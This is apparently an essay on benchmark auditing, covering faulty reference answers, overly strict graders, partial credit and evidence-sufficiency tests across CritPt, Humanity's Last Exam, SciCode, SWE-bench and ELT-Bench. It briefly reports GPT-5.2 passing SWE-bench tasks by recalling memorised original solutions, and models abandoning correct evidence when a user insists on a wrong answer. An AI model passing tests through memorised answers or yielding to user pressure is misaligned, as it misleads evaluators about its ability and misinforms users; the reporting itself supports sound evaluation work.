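In CritPt, this matters more because the official reference answers are secret. The auditors solved the questions themselves and graded the models against their own solutions. They covered 56 of the 70 questions and found faults in 21, of which they repaired 19 and excluded two. The original score came from another organisation, Artificial Analysis, so the runs may have differed in other ways, such as the model's access to tools.

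The repairs made little difference here. On the 56 questions with their original wording, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% against the auditors' references. Its official score on those questions could have been at most 40.4%, even if they included all its original successes. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of this gap to differences in evaluation. Many correct answers may be marked wrong because of errors in the official references or grader, but the auditors' solutions could also contain the same mistakes as the model's answers. Nobody can tell these two explanations apart without the official references.

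The first explanation has some independent support. Ansari and colleagues report that Anthropic obtained expert corrections to 31 CritPt questions, and that its model Fable 5.1 scored 88.4% on the corrected version. That test used a different model, judge and set of corrections, so it supports only the general finding that scores on corrected versions are high.

### Three error rates for one exam

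The disagreement over Humanity's Last Exam shows how much an error rate depends on what counts as a faulty question. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse checked the exam's chemistry and biology questions against published literature, using human reviewers and AI-based analysis. It judged about 29% of the answers to be wrong or misleading and released a smaller, vetted set. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the exam's original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

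The benchmark's creators responded with their own review. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall and about 18% of those in biology, chemistry and health. The second figure rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's, if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. Counting every objection probably overstates the error rate, because a single dissenter may not know the relevant paper, though a majority can also be wrong about a narrow speciality. Auditors should therefore report how many experts checked each question and how many had to object for it to be flagged.

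Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked all 2,500 questions. In the first stage, outside experts judged the question, answer and worked solution separately. Several models also tried each question eight times, which helped reveal strong disagreements with the reference answer. An internal team made the final decision and found that 668 questions needed no change. In the second stage, two expert teams independently proposed repairs to questions that seemed fixable, and internal experts chose or combined the proposals. They certified 1,143 revised questions and labelled the other 689 "uncertain", noting the source of the doubt and the expertise needed to resolve it.

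About a quarter of the exam's text-only questions had a change to their wording or answer, judging by how much models' scores rose after the revisions. The 73% figure is too high an estimate of the faulty share because some of the 1,143 revisions changed only the worked solution, which has no effect on scores, and the 689 uncertain questions may be sound. GPT-5.2 rose from 14.4% to 52.5% on the changed questions and from 33.4% to 43.3% on the full text-only set. If its scores on the other questions stayed the same, dividing its 9.95-point gain on the full set by its 38.04-point gain on the changed questions puts their share at about 26%. The same calculation for six other models gives between 24% and 29%.

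The "full set" has the same questions before and after, so exclusions cannot explain the rise. But the auditors used models to find suspect questions and suggest repairs. They were therefore less likely to notice wrong references that matched the models' answers, and any repair that moved a reference towards those answers would raise scores even if the original reference was right.

One published correction shows how close these decisions can be. The question is about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by letting a second model propose words that the main one accepts or rejects. It asks for the expected acceptance rate when both are the same model. The original answer was slightly below 1, because different calculations on the chip round differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which follows from the theory. They classed the original as an error in the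 answer, but both answers are defensible unless the question specifies exact arithmetic.

The "uncertain" label matters particularly in physics. Among the physics questions that did not pass the first stage, the reviewers judged only 30% of the statements valid and labeled about two thirds uncertain. The reviewers in the Yale-led audit had no such label and classed 86 of their 98 failed questions from the same exam as benchmark errors. The two groups of questions differ, but reviewers with an "uncertain" label might well have applied it to some of those 86.

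### When one fault fails a whole problem

SciCode is a benchmark in which models write programs for scientific research problems. Each problem has several steps, and a model must pass all of them to solve it. Scores had stalled, with the strongest models of 2026 passing around 60% of steps. In *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) suspected that the benchmark was at fault. An expert re-derived the target results for each of the 65 test problems and looked for gaps in the instructions. A second expert then tried to refute every reported fault.

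They found 263 defects, including one problem with no unique answer, which they dropped. Of the rest, 192 could cause a correct solution to fail, eight made a test too lenient, and 62 did not affect grading. Spotting 150 of the 192 required specialist knowledge. In one case, a formula in the reference had −2 instead of +2. The program still ran, but the rotation matrix it produced lacked a property that every rotation matrix must have.

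Another task is to write a matrix as a product of two others, Q and R. At the last step, the programmer can flip the sign of one column of Q and the matching entry of R without changing the product. The test accepted only the flipped version, but the instructions did not mention the flip. Choices like this, which are fixed in the reference answer but not specified in the question, were the largest group of scientific defects, with 77 cases.

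The 192 defects affected 155 of the 287 steps (54%) but 58 of the 64 remaining problems (91%), because a single bad step is enough to fail a problem. Correcting the defects therefore raised scores more on whole problems than on steps. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 58.2% to 98.3% on steps and from 23.4% to 92.2% on problems. All twelve models gained 29 to 40 points on steps and 53 to 70 on problems. Seed 2.1 Pro fell from first to sixth in the ranking on whole problems, although its original lead over GPT-5.6-Sol was only two problems.

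Hu and colleagues used the same 64 problems and the same grading software before and after the corrections. In four models they examined more closely, they traced all 164 newly passed steps to a recorded correction. This is good evidence that the corrections caused the rise. It is less certain that every correction was right, because all the reviewers were co-authors, as they acknowledge.

They also write that no corrected problem accepts a wrong answer, but at least one of the new tests casts doubt on this. The original test for a helium atom simulation required one particular sequence of random numbers. The new one accepts any average energy within 0.05 hartree (an atomic unit of energy) of the true value. The Hartree-Fock approximation, which treats the repulsion between helium's two electrons only on average, is off by about 0.042 hartree, so a program with an error of that size would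 pass.

### Faulty coding tests and remembered answers

When SWE-bench Verified was created in 2024, three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that o3, one of its older models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Another team rechecked every reported fault. Many of the overly strict tests required function names that were missing from the instructions. The reviewers also found that 18.8% of the 138 tasks had tests for features that the task did not mention.

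One such task came from a code change that fixed three separate problems in a mathematical function. The instructions describe only the third problem, but the tests cover all three, so models often fixed that problem correctly and still failed.

A model can pass a test like this if it remembers the original solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the instructions did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned the software version that had introduced the parameter. Keeping faulty tasks can raise the scores of models that saw the answers in training, which is one reason OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

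OpenAI later audited that benchmark too, and withdrew its recommendation. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so the true share could be higher.

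The engineers and the agents differed most over tests that were too lenient, which raise scores rather than lower them. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. The best models now pass 80.3% of the tasks, so if between 27.4% and 34.1% are broken, at least 8% to 14% of all tasks are both broken and passed. Excluding the broken tasks would remove these passes as well as the failures, so the corrected score could be higher or lower.

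## Testing whether the grader rejected a correct or partly correct answer

Once raters know that a question is sound and what its correct answer is, they can test whether the model gave that answer. They should do this without seeing the grade. Someone who knows that an answer failed may go looking for a mistake, and someone who expects the grader to be too strict may excuse a real one. A workable procedure has six steps:

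1. Mix rejected answers with accepted ones and remove the grades and the models' names. In a batch of rejected answers only, the raters know every grade.
2. Write down what the question requires: the facts or quantities, and any unit, precision or form.
3. Find the model's final answer. If there is none, record that separately.
4. Decide whether the answer and the reference are equivalent as answers to this question, and label the answer correct, partly correct, wrong or unclear.
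5. Have a second rater do the same independently, then settle the disagreements.
6. Reveal the grades, mark the false rejections and false acceptances, and note the cause of each.

Step 4 needs the question as well as the reference. One question in Humanity's Last Exam concerns a polymer, modelled as a chain of n points a distance ℓ apart. It asks for the force that pulls the two ends together when the polymer exchanges no heat with its surroundings. The reference is 3E(0)x/(nℓ)², where x is the distance between the ends and E(0) is the kinetic energy at zero extension. GPT-5.6-Sol answered

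F = −(3E(0)x / n²ℓ²) · exp(3x² / 2n²ℓ²)

and added that for very small x this becomes −3E(0)x/n²ℓ². The grader gave 0. Ansari and colleagues count this as a grader error, because the question is about small x, where the exponential factor tends to 1, and the minus sign only means that the force is attractive. A rater who compared the two formulas without the question would see a wrong sign and an unwanted factor.

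### Why graders reject correct answers

The table gives an example of each common cause. The units example is from Huang, Zeng and colleagues' *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a study of programs that check mathematical answers. The algebraic example is from the physics audit, and the others are invented.

| Cause | Model's answer | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "The cables had rusted" | "Corroded cables" |
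| Verbosity | "Corroded cables, which inspectors found in March 2019" | "Corroded cables" |
| Algebraic form | P/(3√6) | √6P/18 |
| Units or scale | 180 minutes | 3 hours |
| Rounding | 0.333 | 1/3 |
| Ordering | "Oslo and Bergen" | "Bergen and Oslo" |
| Unreadable final answer | The right value appears in the working but not on the line that the script reads | The same value |

Whether these answers are correct depends on the question. An answer of 0.333 is wrong if the question asks for an exact fraction, and the order of the cities matters if the question asks for a ranking.

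The algebraic example is the rope-tension problem from PHYBench. Three identical balls touch each other on a smooth table, with a rope tied around them at the height of their centres. A fourth identical ball of weight P rests on top. The tension T follows in four steps:

1. The four centres form a regular tetrahedron. The line from the top ball to each lower ball therefore makes an angle θ with the vertical, where tan θ = 1/√2.
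2. Each lower ball carries a third of the top ball's weight, which pushes it outwards with a force of (P/3) tan θ = P/(3√2).
3. The rope pulls each lower ball in two directions 60° apart. The combined inward pull is 2T cos 30° = √3T.
4. The two forces balance, so T = P/(3√2 · √3) = P/(3√6).

GPT-5.6-Sol gave this answer, which equals the reference, √6P/18. PHYBench's grader scored the answer 0 because the grader uses edit distance, which measures resemblance by counting the changes needed to turn one formula into the other. A formula can closely resemble the reference without being equal to it. For example, √6P/16 differs from the reference by one number but is 12.5% too large.

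Substituting numbers is a better automatic test. With P = 1, both formulas give 0.1361. If two formulas agree at several randomly chosen values of their variables, they are almost certainly equal. But this test would reject the polymer answer even if it ignored the sign. When x is a tenth of nℓ, the exponential factor is 1.015, so the general formula differs from the reference by 1.5%. Someone still has to read the answers that are equivalent to the reference only under a condition in the question.

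PHYBench can also give partial credit for a formula that is close to the reference. Ansari and colleagues counted an answer as accepted only if it received full marks, because partial credit can hide that the grader rejected an equivalent answer. Some of the 40 grader errors they found on PHYBench may therefore have lowered the model's score by less than a full point under the benchmark's own partial-credit scoring.

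### 660 mismatched columns

The most detailed audit of a strict grading script concerns ELT-Bench, which tests whether AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps) can build data pipelines. The agent must extract data from several sources, load it into a database, and transform it into specified tables by writing queries in the database language SQL. A script then compares each column with a reference column, and a table passes only if all its columns match.

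When the benchmark was released, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.5 passed 1% of the tables. In *ELT-Bench-Verified*, Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it passed 46 of 203 tables (22.66%). This still seemed low, since models were scoring above 81% on the related task of turning questions into SQL. The team therefore audited the 81 tasks in which the agent had produced its tables but at least one column failed. These tasks had 660 mismatched columns.

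For each mismatch, another model, Claude Opus 4.5, searched for a query that would reproduce the reference values exactly. It found one for 630 of the 660 columns. A data engineer then read all the model's reports and assigned each column to one class.

| Cause of the mismatch | Columns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's mistake, such as faulty query logic | 442 | 67.0% |
| Script rejected a correct column | 156 | 23.6% |
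| Ambiguous description of the column | 32 | 4.8% |
| Reference values that no reasonable query produces | 30 | 4.5% |

The paper calls the 156 rejections "evaluation false positives", because the script reported errors that did not exist. They are false rejections.

The last three rows add up to 33.0% of the columns, but 67 of the 81 tasks (82.7%) contain at least one such column. The task figure is higher because a task has about eight mismatched columns on average, and one faulty column is enough to count the task. By the same measure, 69 of the 81 tasks (85.2%) contain at least one mistake by the agent, so only 12 failed entirely because of the benchmark. The 82.7% is useful for planning repairs, but the 33.0% is the better estimate of how much of the failure the agent did not cause.

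One of the false rejections concerns a column described only as "The GNP growth rate of the country." For Aruba, the agent gave 0.0441 and the reference gave the same rate as a percentage, 4.41. All 178 values differed by a factor of exactly 100, so the script found no matches. Zanoli and colleagues attribute the rejection to the script, but the description also contributed by not specifying the scale. They acknowledge that other annotators might classify such cases differently. One of their six kinds of false rejection, in which the reference contained duplicate rows, is also a benchmark error in the usual sense. The total of 218 columns is therefore more certain than the 156.

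Three annotators independently classified a random sample of 50 columns. Their agreement, measured with Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters), was 0.851 on whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault and 0.755 on the full list of 14 classes. These values are high, but all three annotators worked from the same AI-written reports, so an error in a report could have misled them all in the same way. The engineer who read all 660 diagnoses did not correct the substance of any, which may mean that the diagnoses were good or that the engineer relied on them too much.

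### What the repairs changed

The team changed the script to accept equivalent formats, such as "true" for 1, a percentage for a decimal, small rounding differences, and rows in a different order when the task specified none. They also removed the 30 columns with faulty reference values. Three engineers tried to write correct queries for these columns, but on average any two of them agreed on only 58% of the columns. The team kept the 32 ambiguous columns because they think agents should be able to handle unclear instructions.

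| Version of the benchmark | Tables passed, of 203 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 46 | 22.66% |
| New script only | 61 | 30.05% |
| Faulty columns removed only | 50 | 24.63% |
| Both changes | 66 | 32.51% |

The new script alone accounts for 15 of the 20 additional passes. It accepted 156 more columns, but few more tables passed because a table still fails if any other column is wrong. A second agent, built differently but running on the same model, went from passing 41 tables to passing 66, so the repairs did not help only the agent whose failures the team had studied.

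The team also tested the new script with a check much like the procedure above. Without knowing what either script had reported, three engineers compared 50 of the agent's columns with the reference values and the column descriptions. They decided by majority vote whether each column was equivalent to its reference.

| Verdicts of the two scripts | Columns | Sampled | Equivalent according to the engineers |
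|---|---|---|---|
| Both accepted | 1,572 | 15 | 15 |
| Only the new script accepted | 156 | 20 | 20 |
| Both rejected | 474 | 15 | 7 |

The second row is good evidence that the new acceptances are right. By the rule of three, at most about 15% of them are likely to be wrong.

The agreement reported for the third row cannot be right. Zanoli and colleagues report that neither script agreed with the engineers on any of these 15 columns. But the engineers had only two labels to choose from, so if they called seven columns equivalent, they called the other eight different, as both scripts had. Both scripts therefore agreed with the engineers on 8 of the 15 columns (53%), and the new script agreed with them on 43 of all 50 columns (86%), not the reported 70%.

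The paper also wrongly treats the seven and the eight as errors in opposite directions, and so concludes that the new script has no bias. The eight are not errors, and the seven are all false rejections. If the same proportion held for all 474 columns, about 220 correct columns would still be failing, more than the new script recovered. Because the sample is so small, the 95% interval runs from about 120 to 330.

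These 474 columns are the ones the audit had attributed to the agent or to an ambiguous description. In nearly half of the sample, engineers who had not seen the AI-written reports contradicted the audit or at least cast doubt on it. If seven in fifteen of the 442 columns blamed on the agent were correct, the agent's share of the mismatches would fall from 67% to about 36%. The search for a matching query may have contributed to these disagreements, because such a query shows how the agent's calculation differed from the reference but not that the agent's version was wrong.

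The engineers may also have been too lenient, for example by passing columns in which only a few rows differed. Zanoli and colleagues describe these cases as subtle and their own corrections as conservative. A larger blind sample of the 474 columns would show who was right. For now, the 32.51% score may still be too low.

### Checkers for mathematical answers

Earlier work on answer equivalence, such as the 2023 study of exact match by Kamalloo and colleagues, dealt mostly with factual questions, where differences in wording cause most false rejections. In mathematics, differences in notation cause more of them.

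Huang and colleagues tested three widely used rule-based checkers, which use hand-written rules to compare a model's answer with the reference. The test set had 8,000 answers to questions from four mathematical datasets. GPT-4o labelled the answers as correct or not, and on a sample of 1,000 its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators (κ = 0.93).

When the checkers accepted an answer from a strong model, it was correct more than 99% of the time. But they accepted only 86% of correct answers on average, 78% on the hardest dataset, and less than 60% on a separate set of science questions. Acceptances from such a checker are therefore reliable, but rejections should be rechecked. In *Rethinking Math Reasoning Evaluation*, Yosef, Anschel and colleagues (2026) report the same weakness in symbolic comparison, which checks whether two expressions are mathematically equal. They find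 that it cannot handle the varied ways models write their answers, and propose a language-model judge instead.

The checkers also rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, which solve harder problems whose answers are more complicated. This can make the gap between models look smaller than it is. Suppose a weak model is right 40% of the time and a strong one 80%, and the checker accepts 98% of the weak model's correct answers but only 86% of the strong one's. Their scores would be about 39% and 69%, so the measured gap would be about 30 points instead of 40.

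Language models can recover many wrongly rejected answers, but they also accept wrong ones. Huang and colleagues gave several small models the answers that a rule-based checker had not accepted. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, recovered 51% of the correct answers among them, and 84% of the answers it accepted were correct. The best checker trained for this purpose recovered 86% of the correct answers, and 90% of the answers it accepted were correct.

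Some of the models marked meaningless text as correct. Larger general-purpose models did so less often, but size alone did not remove the problem. These models are small and old by current standards, so a leading model should make fewer mistakes.

Huang and colleagues recommend running the rules first, then using a model to check only the answers they reject. With one small model, this raised the share of correct answers that were accepted by about three percentage points, and more than 98% of all accepted answers were still correct. Because the second stage can only raise the score, evaluators should read a sample of the answers it accepts.

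### Required and optional content

Many rejected answers are partly correct. To grade them fairly, raters have to separate what the question requires from what the reference happens to contain. They can split the reference into points and decide which ones are required before they read the model's answer.

Suppose the footbridge question is "Which faults led the town to close the bridge?" and the model answers "corroded cables". The reference answer is long and covers four points.

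| Point in the reference | Status | In the model's answer? |
|---|---|---|
| The cables were corroded | Required | Yes |
| A tower was cracked | Required | No |
| The council inspected the bridge every year | Optional | No |
| The bridge reopened in 2021 | Optional | No |

The answer scores 1/4 if every point counts, 1/2 if only the required points count, and 0 under an all-or-nothing rule. If the question had been "Name one fault that led to the closure", the same answer would be fully correct and a low score would be an evaluation error.

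References are often too long when experts write them freely, as paper authors did for PeerQA. A metric that measures how much of the reference an answer covers penalises the model for omitting things nobody asked about. Raters should mark such points as optional rather than label the answer partly correct. They should also record false additions separately, because a count of the points covered would miss them. For example, "Corroded cables, a cracked tower and flood damage" contains both required points but also a mistake.

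### Half credit in engineering problems

*ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler scoring rule. The benchmark's 150 programs generate engineering problems with varying numbers and compute the correct answers. An answer scores 1 if every requested value is right, 0.5 if only some are, and 0 if none is or if the response has no readable final answer. The five best models lost only 231 of 11,250 possible points, about 2%.

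| Source of the lost points | Points |
|---|---|
| No readable final answer | 71 |
| 68 partly correct answers at half credit | 34 |
| Answers marked incorrect | 126 |

Nearly a third of the loss comes from responses with no readable answer, which don't show whether the models can solve the problems. The benchmark's rules count a readable answer as part of the task, so these zeros are not false rejections, but they can change a ranking. GLM-5.3 returned 99 empty responses after reaching the length limit, and it rises from seventh place to first if only readable answers count.

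Not all of the 126 "incorrect" verdicts are grading errors. In 38 cases, the answer was within 0.2% of the right value but did not have the number of digits the question prescribed. Another five were symbolic answers to a single type of problem, and neither explanation applies to the remaining 83. Experts also reread a sample of the verdicts on all eleven models. They confirmed 75 of 86 "incorrect" verdicts and judged eight of the 86 answers correct. If the same share of the 126 answers were correct, about 12 would be false rejections. The share could be higher among the top five models, because the sample includes weaker models, which make more real mistakes.

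Half credit was much less accurate for individual answers. In 36 expert readings of answers that the checker had marked partly correct, the experts called the answer fully correct 18 times and incorrect nine times, so at most nine readings supported half credit. If those nine did, the average deserved score was 0.625, not far from the 0.5 that the checker gave, because the errors partly cancelled out.

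One answer that deserved more credit was about a digital signal. The reference was cos(15πn/8) and the model wrote cos(πn/8). These are equal for every whole number n, because 15πn/8 = 2πn − πn/8, and a cosine doesn't change when you add whole turns or reverse the sign of the angle. The checker compared the numbers in the two formulas and found only one of the three it was looking for.

Gull and colleagues also show a checker accepting a wrong answer, on a question about the average time in a queue. The exact value was 3.4475 minutes, and the reference answer was 3.45. The model answered 3.44, which the checker accepted because it allows a difference of one unit in the last digit. Both experts called the answer incorrect, since 3.4475 does not round to 3.44. A tolerance that prevents false rejections will usually allow a few wrong answers like this one.

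When Gull and colleagues gave partly correct answers credit in proportion to the number of correct parts instead of a flat half, the order of all eleven models stayed the same. The choice of rule made little difference because few answers were partly correct. It would matter more on a benchmark with long answers, where most responses include some correct parts and omit others.

### Partial credit for written reasoning

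Some graders mark a whole solution, not just its result. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues score mathematical proofs from 0 to 7. They had experts mark a set of model-written proofs because no reliable automatic grader for them existed. On such a scale, a grader can recognise that a solution is flawed and still give it the wrong mark.

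In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how far language-model judges differ from human markers. They collected 224 handwritten answers to 14 high-school exam problems and had experts mark them step by step. A second person re-marked 50 of the answers and gave the same mark in 82% of cases. The two marks never differed by two points or more.

The judges did much worse. Qwen 3.5 Plus and Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the four tested, gave the experts' exact mark for only 38% of the answers and were off by at least two points on 26% and 29%, respectively. They did better on solutions that language models had written to the same problems, which are more relevant to evaluating language models. Gemini 3 Pro gave the exact mark for 68% of these solutions, but it still disagreed seriously with the experts on 13%, where it was off by at least two points.

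Adding a separate verification step to the prompt did not help Gemini 3 Pro, which was off by two points or more on 35% of the students' answers with the step and 29% without it. Newer models may do better, but stronger problem-solving alone does not guarantee this, since GPT-5.2 was less accurate than Gemini 3 Pro on both sets.

Mao and colleagues then took the 64 student answers on which Gemini 3 Pro's score was off by at least two points and sorted them by the cause of the error. A language model proposed the causes, and experts corrected them.

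| Cause of the disagreement | Answers |
|---|---|
| The judge gave unearned credit after a calculation error | 26 |
| The judge was too lenient about gaps in the logic | 20 |
| Unusual layout or skipped steps confused the judge | 18 |

In the first two groups, which make up 46 of the 64 cases, the judge was mostly too generous, whereas string rules and mathematical checkers are usually too strict. A team that replaces exact match with a judge that gives partial credit may remove many false rejections but start rewarding reasoning that the answer does not contain.

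The largest group also depends on whether the marking scheme gives credit for correct work that follows a mistake. If a student miscalculates the slope of a line, then uses the wrong slope correctly to write the line's equation, some schemes give credit for the second step and others do not. The scheme should therefore state its rule and require the judge to point to the written step behind every mark it awards. Human raters who check the judge need the same scheme, or their disagreements with the judge may only reflect different conventions.

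## Separating missing evidence from faulty reasoning

If the question and reference are sound but the model's answer is wrong, the supplied text may have lacked needed information, or the model may have misused text that was sufficient. To tell these apart, raters can ask whether a competent reader could answer the question from that text alone.

### A test of sufficiency

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in retrieval-augmented generation, where a retriever finds text and a language model answers from it. The paper calls context sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question, and insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. The definition does not involve the reference answer, so a text can be sufficient and still contain a factual mistake.

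Their examples of borderline cases allow a reader to combine facts from the text but not to invent a link between them. "Bob's mother was born in New York" does not show where Bob was born, unless the text adds that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. "Ali lives in Paris" does not show which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding a sentence about Ali taking the train from Paris to Marseille would show that the country is France.

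Raters can apply the test in four steps:

1. Take the question and exactly the text the model received, cut off where the model's copy was. Hide the model's answer and the reference.
2. Agree on what background knowledge the reader may use. The train to Marseille, for instance, helps only a reader who knows some geography.
3. Have the reader write an answer and mark the sentences that support it, or write down what is missing.
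4. Compare this answer with the reference. If they match, the text was sufficient. If the reader confidently reached a different answer, check the source and the reference again before blaming the model.

Searching the text for the reference answer is a quicker but less reliable test. On 115 cases labelled by people, Joren and colleagues found that it was right 81% of the time, while Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 language model, reached 93% without seeing the reference answer. The search misses answers that the text expresses in another form. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how many publications a researcher has. A web page that lists seven papers answers it, even if the figure 7 never appears.

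### Four cases

The table applies the test to the footbridge question, whose reference answer is "corroded cables".

| Case | Text the model received | What probably needs repair |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence not retrieved | A paragraph about the cost of the repairs | The search |
| Retrieved but not interpretable | "The council closed the bridge because of the defect described in section 2", without section 2 | The way the system cuts documents into passages |
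| Only implicit | "The bridge reopened after workers replaced two rusty cables" | The evidence or the model, depending on how safe the inference is |
| Sufficient but misused | A paragraph that blames the cables and mentions a flood in passing; the model answered "the flood" | The model |

PeerQA classifies evidence using similar distinctions. The implicit case is the hardest to label, because workers might have replaced the cables during a closure that had another cause. Raters should call the text sufficient only if they would give the answer themselves without a warning.

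Missing evidence may still be the model's fault, because many systems let the model write its own search queries. *Doctor-RAG* (2026) therefore divides these cases again. If the model sent at least one valid query and the search returned irrelevant or incomplete text, the retriever is at fault. If the model never sent a valid query, the failure is a search error. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Qwen3-32B averaged fewer than one search per question, although it was instructed to use the search tool, while GPT-4.1 averaged about nine.

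### Changing the evidence and asking again

Evaluators can judge whether the evidence given to a model was sufficient by reading it, but they can't tell from reading alone whether better evidence would have led that model to the right answer. They can test this by changing the evidence and rerunning the model with the same instructions and settings. They should run each version several times, since a model's answers vary.

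In this invented example, the retriever supplies the paragraph that refers to section 2, along with several others about the bridge. The model answers "flood damage". The evaluator then runs five versions of the prompt ten times each:

1. Repeat the original prompt, to see whether the failure is stable.
2. Remove the evidence and ask the question alone.
3. Replace the evidence with unhelpful text of the same length.
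4. Restore the original evidence and add its surrounding context, here section 2.
5. Replace everything with the gold evidence, which states that inspectors found corroded cables and that the council closed the bridge because of them.

| Version | Correct answers | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0 of 10 | The failure is not a one-off slip. |
| No text | 0 of 10, mostly "flood damage" | The model produces this wrong answer even without the retrieved text. |
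| Unhelpful text | 0 of 10 | Any text of this length is not enough. |
| Original text and section 2 | 8 of 10 | The original passage needed its surroundings. |
| Gold evidence | 10 of 10 | The model can answer when the text is clear. |

Together, these results suggest that the system retrieved the evidence but the model could not interpret it. Other results would suggest different causes. If the model still answered "flood damage" from the gold evidence, and a reader could answer correctly from the same text, "reasoning error" would be the best label. If section 2 made no difference but the gold evidence did, the other paragraphs might have distracted the model. If the model was right with no text, it had probably learned the answer in training and the retrieved text misled it.

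To test for implicit evidence, the evaluator can give the model the sentence about replacing rusty cables, first alone and then with another sentence that states the cause. If the model answers correctly only with the added sentence, it did not draw the inference from the first, and the reader's verdict determines whether it should have.

If replacing the retrieved text with gold evidence changes the answer, that still does not prove what caused the original failure. The swap supplies any missing fact, but it also shortens the prompt, removes distractions and shows the model which passage matters. It could therefore fix the answer even if the retrieved text already contained the gold passage. The evaluator should first check whether it did, then also try adding the gold passage without removing anything.

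The problem is greater for agents that search in several steps. *CoSearch* (2026) moved documents containing the answer to the top of an agent's search results during a run. Each improved result could influence all of the agent's later reasoning and queries, so the gain measures the effect of better retrieval on the whole run, not on one step.

An unchanged answer doesn't prove bad reasoning either, because the gold evidence may be incomplete or the grader may be rejecting a correct answer again.

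### How much better evidence helps

Giving a model the documents that support the correct answer can greatly improve its accuracy. BrowseComp-Plus has 830 difficult questions, a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, and supporting documents that people have verified for each question. GPT-4.1 answered 14.58% of the questions correctly with keyword search, 35.42% with a stronger retriever, and 93.49% with all the supporting documents in the prompt.

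That left about 54 wrong answers. Annotators reviewed each case and confirmed that the documents contained the answer, so Chen and colleagues attribute all of these failures to the model's reasoning. The review rules out missing evidence, but GPT-4.1 was also the grader, and the published account does not mention a separate check for correct answers marked wrong.

Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 10.36% with the stronger retriever to 83.25% when it was given the supporting documents. Of its roughly 139 remaining failures, 50 occurred because the documents exceeded the model's input limit. Counting all 139 as reasoning errors would have overstated the model's reasoning errors by more than half.

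Chen and colleagues also tested how access to full documents affected accuracy. The search tool normally showed only the first 512 tokens of each document. When GPT-4.1 could open whole documents, its accuracy rose from 35.42% to 43.61%. The model also searched slightly more often, so the extra text may not account for the entire gain.

Evaluators can also correct one stage of a system at a time. *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) reports accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99 when a retail question-answering system received gold evidence for every step. Giving it the right plan or the right intermediate answers also improved accuracy. Different corrections can fix the same failure, so evaluators cannot add up the gains from each to get a breakdown of failures by cause.

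### Evidence that arrives but goes unused

Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, ran the most detailed of these experiments. They took 1,843 cases where one of four open-weight models had answered a BrowseComp-Plus question wrongly from memory. They then gave the model no evidence, neutral text on a related topic, partial text from supporting documents that lacked the answer, or complete text that included it. The neutral and partial texts were within 10% of the complete text's length.

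With complete evidence, the models answered 1,641 of the 1,843 cases (89%) correctly. Length does not explain the improvement. When the prompt also included the model's old answer as a tentative guess, accuracy was 87.3 percentage points higher with complete evidence than with neutral text. One model, Nemotron, accounted for 140 of the 202 cases that the models did not answer correctly with complete evidence.

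The team then kept the complete evidence fixed and changed only the conversation. When the prompt included the model's old wrong answer as a confident statement, Nemotron's accuracy fell from 73.2% to 57.2%. When a user insisted on that answer and asked for confirmation, accuracy fell to 40.3%. A rater who saw only the question and the passages would classify these failures as reasoning errors and miss what triggered them. Error analysts should therefore keep the full prompt, including earlier turns.

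A second experiment let two of the models search for themselves, on 26 questions for Nemotron and 25 for Qwen3.5. Even when the right page was placed first in the search results, each model opened a source containing the decisive evidence in fewer than half of the runs. Putting the decisive passage directly into the prompt raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron, compared with a neutral passage. Evidence should therefore count as delivered only if the relevant passage entered the model's context.

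In 19 of 51 runs with the decisive passage in the prompt, Nemotron also kept searching until it reached the 20-round limit and returned no answer. Of its 26 readable answers, 21 were correct. The strict scoring script also rejected four correct answers in these runs because they were in bold type. Without a separate class for unfinished runs, a rater might have blamed Nemotron's reading of the evidence for what was mostly a failure to stop searching.

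This experiment was small, with one run per question in each condition. In the larger experiment, "complete" meant only that the text contained the answer and came from a relevant document. Nobody checked independently that each text supported every step of the reasoning, so some of the 202 remaining failures could be due to insufficient evidence.

### Automatic rules for assigning the cause

*Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (2026) labels failures automatically by comparing the retrieved text with the gold evidence. If any gold evidence is missing, it labels the failure an external fault. If all of it is present and the answer is wrong, it labels the failure a reasoning flaw. This rule takes little effort to apply, but it treats a question as unsolvable when gold evidence is missing, even if another retrieved passage contains the same fact.

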